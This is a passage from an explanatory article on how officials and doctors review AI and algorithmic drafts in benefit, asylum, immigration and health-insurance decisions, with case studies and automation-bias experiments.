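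The tool saved 25 minutes a case, removing 40 minutes of writing and adding 15 of checking. A caseworker who read as carefully as before would need 95 minutes a case and could finish five a day. A quota of five would have passed the whole benefit on to people waiting for decisions without making anyone read less carefully. Managers set the quota at eight because handling time had halved in the trial. Even an honest trial could easily produce that result, because caseworkers with a draft in front of them read less of the file, and skipped reading shows up as time saved in a log of minutes per case. Under the higher quota, a caseworker with doubts about a case can no longer go back and read the rest of the file without falling behind.

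A caseworker's manager will notice a missed quota the same week, but a wrong refusal may come to light a year later on appeal, or never. A caseworker who stops reading the drafts therefore looks good by her agency's measures. Accurate drafts also make it more tempting to stop. If 98% of drafts are right, someone who signs eight a day will meet a wrong one about every six working days, and the reading she does in between will seem pointless. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, predicted this in The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

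### The Home Office pilots

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published more about its tools than Nevada has. One tool summarizes the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's home country and summarizes what it finds. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner and a university researcher, both tools use GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

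Neither tool drafts a decision. Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). But the interview is often most of the evidence in an asylum claim, and one inconsistent date can lead to a refusal, so a summary that gets a date wrong could still determine the outcome.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots in four units, which the department chose because they were available.

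| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers logged the details of their own cases. They spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts when they had a summary, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. In the invented example above, the tool saved writing time, and a quota then led to less reading. Here the summary reduces reading time directly. That may be harmless if a caseworker already knows the case and uses the summary to refresh her memory, as several in the pilot described doing. It is more worrying if she has never read the transcript.

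The Home Office concluded that the summaries did not affect the quality of decisions. But technical specialists had checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not test whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, which matters once the specialists stop checking. If the specialists keep checking every summary permanently, their time has to be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did in 2024, but caseworkers would also have less reason to look for them.

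The department had reviewers assess the quality of a sample of decisions from each group, and similar proportions passed. It did not publish the proportions or the sample sizes, and a real difference would be easy to miss in small samples. If reviewers looked at 50 decisions from each group and the tool had cut the pass rate from 90% to 80%, a standard statistical test would fail to detect the drop about seven times in ten.

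The department also interviewed 11 caseworkers who had used the summaries, and none thought a summary had influenced a decision. They may be right, but a caseworker who did not notice that a summary had left something out could not report how the omission affected a decision.

The summaries were also harder to check than they needed to be, because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they looked for the passages themselves. Those who checked most carefully would have gained least from the tool. About six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

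The policy search tool looks safer because it provides references, caseworkers must still open the full country note, and they can search again if they get a poor answer. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

On the day the evaluation of the pilots came out, Angela Eagle, then the minister for asylum, told a radio station that the tools meant "significant increases in productivity", as quoted in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). She probably meant more decisions, though the hour saved on each case (if the two savings add up) could instead go into reading difficult transcripts twice. The department was more cautious, and its evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and then running a larger study.

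The digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that every asylum decision-maker had access to the policy search tool by January 2026. It is less clear how widely the summary tool has spread. In another answer on Parallel Parliament in March, Norris still described both as tools the department had piloted, while Alsherif and Deen wrote in June that the Home Office was using both in casework.

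They argue that this use could be unlawful, partly because both tools write new text instead of only retrieving existing text. A legal opinion published in 2026 reached a similar view. According to EIN, a British information service on immigration law, it says that the Home Office may be breaching its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality, and that refused applicants could challenge decisions on this basis. An applicant would first have to learn that a caseworker had used a summary. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on the tools.

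### A health scientist refused over electrical work

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. It described her job as wiring control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming, and troubleshooting. She had never done this work or claimed to, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which draws on the Toronto Star's report.

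A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter said that the department had used generative AI in processing the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. This account comes from the Star, as quoted by haroldbasset in the Slashdot post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believes that the software "hallucinated my client's job description". The department replied that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no part in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline misstates Adé's nationality. The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider, but no outcome seems to be public.

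Nobody outside the department has established that a model invented the duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, thinks the department assessed her against the wrong entry in Canada's official list of occupations. If so, the electrical duties might come from a genuine description of a different job, and an officer can make that mistake without software. The duties could also have come from another applicant's file.

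The officer's check failed on any of these accounts. If the model wrote the passage about control panels, the officer missed an error in the passage that mattered most, despite the assurance that an officer had verified all the generated content. If a person made the mistake, the officer still refused a biomedical researcher because she was not an electrician, even though her employment documents were in the file. An error by the model would be closer to quiet delegation, since a false summary would have determined the outcome without anyone deciding that it should. The generated text and the officer's notes would probably show whether the model or a person made the mistake, and Vukelic has said he would love to see what the officer saw.

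The department's statements about its own rules are hard to reconcile. In November 2024, it told Parliament that it used no "external" generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). In a briefing note for its minister dated two weeks before Adé's refusal, the department said it did not allow any generative AI to support such decisions (IRCC, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, 2026). Yet the note's next item lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies the department uses. The note also announces a new internal chatbot to help staff with writing, summarizing and analysis, but it is not known whether Adé's officer used that or something else.

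Later in the year, the department said that officers may not use generative AI "when deciding an application", according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. These statements are consistent only if summarizing an applicant's work history is not part of deciding her case, but the description of Adé's work history was the only ground for refusing her.

Canadian officers were already short of time. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each application for a temporary visa. That figure does not cover permanent residence applications like Adé's, and the tools that sort temporary applications are mostly older, rules-based software. But an officer with two minutes can hardly read a study plan and bank records, so she has to rely on whatever a person or a program has prepared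 for her. Fluent summaries from a language model may make the files easier to get through without giving her time to check any of them.

A November 2026 ruling gives good reason not to blame a model for every fabrication. Canada's Refugee Protection Division, part of a tribunal separate from IRCC, had stripped a man of his refugee status in 2024, based partly on a quotation it attributed to the Federal Court. The court found that the quotation appeared in none of its decisions. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that the man's own lawyer doubts AI was involved and suspects the adjudicator misread a large pile of case law. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. The judge called it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from, but sent the case back because the false authority bore on the central question.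 Adé could have made the same argument in court without proving that a model had written her job description.

### Shorter waits and more uniform decisions

The agencies have good reasons for wanting these tools. When Sewell took over Nevada's department in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting, many of them from people who could not pay rent or keep a car until somebody ruled. In Britain, appeals against asylum refusals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN, and the government was planning a time limit. A correct decision that arrives a year late can do as much damage as a wrong one corrected within a month. Caseworkers also get tired reading 50-page transcripts, and may well miss more than they would if they were alert and started from a decent summary.

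In Nevada, though, referees had cleared most of the appeals backlog before the tool arrived. Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024 that fewer than 5,000 appeals remained. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* had reported more than 10,000 that year, so the backlog was either shrinking fast or hard to count. The smaller backlog weakens the original argument for buying the tool, but it also lets the department give referees more time with the drafts.

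Amy Perez, who worked on modernizing unemployment systems for Colorado and the federal government, told Gizmodo that there is a level of risk to accept "with humans and with AI", and that agencies should deploy a tool only if it is at least as good as a person. That standard seems right, but Nevada's department can't tell from its 90% requirement alone whether the tool meets it. It would also need to know how often referees working alone get appeals wrong, and it doesn't seem to have published that figure. If referees err 15% of the time, a tool that errs 10% of the time is an improvement even with lazy review, but if they err 3% of the time, it is an improvement only if they catch most of its mistakes.

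DETR also promises more consistent rulings. Two claimants who lost their jobs in the same way should get the same answer, and with human referees they sometimes don't. A shared tool that looks up the same statutes and past appeals could well reduce these differences, though the department has offered no measurements. But the tool's mistakes will be uniform too. A model that retrieves the wrong statute may do so in every similar appeal, while one referee's misunderstanding affects only that referee's cases. A repeated error is at least easier to find and reverse than a hundred unrelated ones, if the agency keeps the drafts and somebody has time to compare them.

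## Health insurers and the doctors who sign denials

A referee in Nevada can sign drafts that grant or refuse benefits, but the rules for American health insurers treat approvals and denials differently. An insurer's software may approve a treatment by itself, but many states let only a doctor or another qualified clinician refuse one as medically unnecessary. This protects patients only if the person who signs has considered the case. In early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, doctors at one large insurer seem to have signed hundreds of thousands of denials without considering the cases.

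### How an insurer refuses to pay

A health plan promises to pay for covered care that is medically necessary, which roughly means that it suits the patient's condition and follows accepted medical practice. An insurer can check this before treatment, when a doctor asks for approval (called prior authorization), or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Software first checks whether the patient is insured and whether the procedure code fits the diagnosis code. A nurse then compares the patient's records with the plan's written criteria. If the request seems to fail them, it goes to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs.

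The criteria describe typical patients, so somebody has to judge whether each patient is typical. Regulators told ProPublica that medical directors should examine the records, read the coverage policy and use their own expertise. That takes time, and former insurance executives said a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Insurers often spent less by paying for an inexpensive test than by questioning the bill.

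### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna used a system called PXDX to deny claims. The system, which Cigna had developed more than a decade earlier, listed tests and procedures with the diagnoses that justified each one. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. PXDX needed little more than a lookup table and did not use a language model.

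According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims over the period.

Cigna's plans for a nerve test show why speed mattered. In 2014, the company estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a normal denial costs a few hundred dollars to process, having doctors read the files would have cost more than the plan saved. In another document, the company predicted that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

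Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients whose claims were rejected still got the bill, however. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and nobody outside the company knows how many claims PXDX approved.

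Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind PXDX, defended it on other grounds. He argued that the list caught only claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that paying doctors to open each file would add to the cost of medicine. A doctor's review would add nothing if the list were always right, but Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered for his bone pain, even though the test found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have had one documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor did look at the case, so human review does not guarantee a sensible answer either.

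If the reporting is right, PXDX was quiet delegation without a language model. State law required a doctor to make the decision, but Cigna used a list to make it and put a doctor's name on the letter. A former executive said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, but an insurer cannot excuse its doctors from a legal duty. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

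In a congressional letter that followed, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that about 80% of Cigna's prior authorization denials, which are separate from its PXDX denials, were later overturned, ProPublica reported. She suggested that PXDX denials might be wrong as often. That's possible, but people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

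The best-known lawsuit also concerns older software, UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which is not a language model. It uses data on earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued the company. They allege that it used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

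A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denied that the tool is used to make coverage decisions and said it only helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Even if the denial is accurate, a staff target may have limited employees' freedom to depart from the algorithm's forecast. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. An employee held to that in every case could barely depart from the forecast, even if she was officially the one deciding. If the goal applied to the average of many stays, she could still make exceptions, as long as she made up for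 them elsewhere. Internal records should show which way the goal was applied.

UnitedHealth opposed the patients' requests for those records in a *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). On 9 March 2026, the court ordered the company to make broad disclosures about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May, the court moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

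By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The dispute arose because the patients also want back part of their premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). They presumably argue that a plan in which software makes the decisions is worth less than the one they paid for. That would harm every member, including those whose claims UnitedHealth paid. The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care.

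### What a language model would add

PXDX could compare codes but not read medical records, which limited batch denials to cheap tests where a mismatch between two codes seemed like enough reason to refuse. A request for back surgery depends on years of notes, letters and scan reports, which insurers had to pay a nurse or doctor to read. A language model can read the same file, pick out the passages relevant to each criterion, recommend a decision and draft the letter. An insurer could then refuse an expensive treatment almost as cheaply as Cigna refused a blood test.

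A language model would also write better denial letters. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his was so vague. A model would probably have cited his chart, and he might have concluded that a doctor had studied it.

The summary may be riskier than the letter because a note about six weeks of physiotherapy could be left out, like the specialist's letter in the disability claim, without the doctor noticing. She would still have spent several minutes on the case, so an audit of her working time would find nothing wrong with her review.

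It is harder to establish how often insurers use language models in these ways. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators. In that survey, 92% of health insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning, planned to, or planned to explore it. The figure covers uses from fraud detection to chatbots and includes insurers that were only considering the technology, so it doesn't show how many use a language model to summarize records or recommend denials.

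Medicare's pilot, WISeR, is not much clearer. CMS requires the companies running it to use "enhanced technologies", and its examples include AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic". Those terms could describe a language model or something like PXDX. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records, including any tests for hallucinations. In September 2026, after receiving about 1,000 pages, it still wrote that little was known about the companies' AI systems. Its account of the records identifies no denial drafted by a language model. EFF has since published the six companies' applications to join the pilot, which may describe their software in more detail.

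Outsiders see little because the insurer or its supplier holds the prompts, drafts and logs, and medical files are private. A patient receives only a letter stating a clinician's decision. Only one of the six WISeR companies answered questions in any depth for Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, and companies referred questions about data to CMS. In the UnitedHealth case, the order for broad disclosure came more than two years after the lawsuit was filed.

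### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in reviews, but the tool must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

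Other states have followed with different wording. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that press insurers to show that AI complements human judgment in these reviews.

| Rule | What makes a denial a human decision | Who checks | Would an instant signature do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A competent clinician considers the patient's history and circumstances | State health plan and insurance regulators | No |
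| Texas, SB 815 | No automated system makes the denial, "wholly or partly" | State insurance department | Probably not |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgment | State insurance department | No |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician reviews each denial | CMS | Unclear |

Cigna's method, as ProPublica described it, would break all three state laws. A regulator could prove this fairly easily, because Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

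These laws are harder to apply to a doctor who spends three minutes on a model's summary and recommendation. In California, the insurer would argue that she considered the patient's history because the summary described it. In Texas, the words "wholly or partly" might cover a recommendation that she followed, but the insurer would reply that she made the whole determination herself. None of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires a record of which pages the reviewer opened. Without such a record, a regulator can't identify a doctor who read only what a model selected, though it can still catch one who reviewed nothing.

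The laws also leave out many patients. State insurance law generally does not govern Medicare, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. SB 1120's rule about group data addresses almost exactly what the nH Predict complaint alleges, but the patients in that lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under federal rules. Those rules also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

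### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the federal government's insurance for older and disabled people, has rarely required prior authorization. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee operations, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. If they don't request it, the claim is reviewed before payment.

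CMS chose one technology company per state to do the reviews. Medicare's existing contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the company's answer. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The government made this transfer openly, so it is not quiet delegation. It is unclear whether the companies' clinicians then leave the decision to software, which CMS has not permitted for denials.

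Software may approve a request without human involvement. For a denial, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case "to confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. That wording suggests that the clinician starts from a proposed denial. The document sets no minimum review time. At a public session in July 2025, CMS officials declined to clarify the nature and extent of the review, according to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste*. CMS promises "rigorous clinical oversight", which would be hard to reconcile with a one-second signature. But its audits check whether decisions match the coverage criteria, so a clinician who signed correct denials without reading them might pass.

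The companies earn money from denials. CMS works out each payment roughly as follows:

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. Suppose a service costs $2,000, the discount is 3% and the company's rate is 15% (the cost and the rate are invented). The company then earns $291 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval.

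Under CMS's rules, a company loses its fee if the patient or doctor wins on appeal. It gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and must bear the cost of every resubmitted request, which gives it a reason to get the first answer right. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company for poor work.

The quality adjustment is a weak deterrent to careless reviewing. According to EFF, a low score cuts a company's payments by only 5–10%. A company that lost the full 10% would make up the difference if careless reviewing raised its number of paid denials by about 11%. It would still risk losing the contract, so the calculation doesn't show that any company has done this. But an overturned denial costs the company little beyond the fee and the handling, and many patients never appeal.

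In early results from Texas, the companies' systems initially approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit and AASM, the American sleep medicine association, later summarized. If the first figure is what software approved unaided, then of every 100 requests, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 that the software had not, which would be good evidence that they were not rubber-stamping its denials. If the extra approvals came only after doctors had received a refusal and tried again, the same numbers would be evidence of a poor first review.

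EFF found that Virtix, the WISeR company for Washington state, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% of requests nationally, but CMS picked services for WISeR that it already suspected of waste. This makes Virtix's denials hard to interpret and the comparison with Medicare Advantage less useful.

### What CMS has enforced

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent formal letters to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. It asked Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". It demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal was late, and threatened to withhold payment.

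Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and said they had not affected clinical review. Most of the complaints Hanson describes concern late or missing paperwork. Only the letter to Virtix comes close to an inquiry into how a company reached its decisions, and Hanson mentions no demand for records of how long clinicians spent on a case.

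About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was, according to EFF. The rules allow that because only denials need a clinician's signature. Delays don't need one either, even though a patient whose request sits unanswered for weeks goes without care for that time. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. California's law also bars software from delaying care, but it does not apply to Medicare.

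GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled. WISeR continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to use the next spending bill to stop it.

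## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a wrong draft

The rules for American health insurers rely on clinicians to notice when a proposed denial is wrong, and Nevada relies on its referees in the same way. Psychologists were testing whether reviewers catch such errors long before language models existed, and researchers have since repeated the tests with AI drafts and advice. Most of the subjects are doctors. None of the experiments below planted mistakes in drafts for judges, clerks or caseworkers, so the evidence about those reviewers is indirect.

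### Acting on bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Research on automation bias began in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were writing about it by 1996. The bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm even though every gauge reads normal. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no alarm sounded.

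AI drafts can lead reviewers to act on bad advice or to miss information the draft leaves out. A judge who signs an order citing an invented case makes the first error. The official in the disability claim makes the second, because the summary left out the specialist's letter.

An experiment with X-rays shows how strongly bad advice can influence expert judgment. As *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the ratings themselves, and no language model was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

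| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare bad advice with good advice, so they overstate the harm that bad advice does compared with no advice. Some of the radiologists would have misread some of those 12 images unaided. Even so, the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of them correctly, though reading such images is their daily work.

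### Doctors who edited a model's messages

The experiment closest to reviewing an official letter comes from medicine. American patients send their doctors questions through online portals, and more than 100 health systems now use generative AI for drafting the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors:

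- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four wrong drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and one doctor fixed all four.

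Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth edited the message but left the mistake in. Their edits may have improved the tone or length, but the child would still have stayed at home. An agency that counts edits as proof of review would have recorded these doctors as having checked the draft.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had sent at least one error, so at least 14 doctors thought the drafts were safe after sending an error to a fictitious patient. Reviewers' own opinions are therefore poor evidence of how well they review. The same is true of the British caseworkers who told the Home Office that no AI summary had influenced their decisions.

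Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. A hurried doctor might also miss ketoacidosis without a draft, and one who didn't know the current vaccine guidance would have given the old advice anyway. So the experiment doesn't show how many of the misses the drafts caused, but it does measure how well review protected against wrong drafts, which is what a patient or benefit claimant needs to know.

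### Faulty advice that people could ignore

The doctors in that experiment had to work from a draft, but those in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, could choose whether to look at the model's advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

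Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The gap in how often doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right was slightly larger, at 18 points.

The scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which neither group saw a planted error. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger. As with the mammograms, the comparison is between bad advice and good advice. A third group without AI would have shown whether the flawed recommendations made doctors perform worse than they would have on their own.

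*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers to puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. Some participants worked without AI. Others had a chatbot beside the puzzle and could ignore it, consult it or overrule it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

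Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, and scored lower on reasoning ability.

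Their figures also explain why people keep consulting a tool that sometimes misleads them. If it is right with probability p, and the gains and losses stay the same whatever p is, then it helps on average when

25 × p > 15 × (1 − p)

which is true for any p above 37.5%. Current models are far more accurate than that on most questions, so relying on them often makes sense for someone who wants a good average score. A benefits claimant does not receive the average, however. She receives one decision, and if the draft is wrong, the reviewer's excellent record on other people's cases doesn't help her.

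### People who resisted the machine

Other experiments found much less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three studies, with between 605 and 1,345 participants, in which people evaluated teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, and people often overrode it.

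That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a person. Someone who trusts both too much would show no automation bias on that test and could still catch very few wrong drafts.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found that participants followed advice selectively. In the second study, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third study, whose participants were actual civil servants. That study ran shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits, partly with a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. The results therefore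 don't show that officials in general follow advice in line with stereotypes. But an office that catches 40% of errors overall might be catching 60% of the errors that hurt one group and 20% of those that hurt another, and the overall rate would not show the difference.

In live use, too, doctors have been less passive than in the simulation. Physician's Weekly describes a pilot in which 162 clinicians used only 20% of the AI-drafted replies on average, and their reading and writing times did not change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors across live pilots adopted few drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. A comparison of 10,679 primary care replies, summarized in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no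 less time replying, and that they changed the substance of the drafts but kept the pleasantries.

More recent work supports this. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of a portal in which doctors had to do extra editing because the drafts contained errors and superfluous details. Honest review takes time, so when a drafting tool saves an office all the time the vendor promised, a manager has reason to suspect that the drafts are not being properly checked.

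These pilots had no planted errors, so they can't be used to measure how often reviewers catch a wrong draft. A doctor who discards four drafts in five has learned that the drafts are mediocre. She may read the fifth carefully, or she may have picked it because it looked fine. Many of the pilots also used GPT-4, whose drafts were easier to distrust than those of current models.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. The researchers checked the specialists' notes for signs of deference to the chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the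 specialists then examined the patients themselves, whereas an asylum caseworker given a summary can check it only against the transcript.

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors with access to a language model did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement from AI help. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms, even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. It also reported that experts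 do this most.

The two sets of results are compatible. The same doctor may accept a bad draft and reject a good diagnosis because she hasn't done the work needed to judge either one. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer bad drafts but also to reject more good diagnoses.

### Judges with a chatbot

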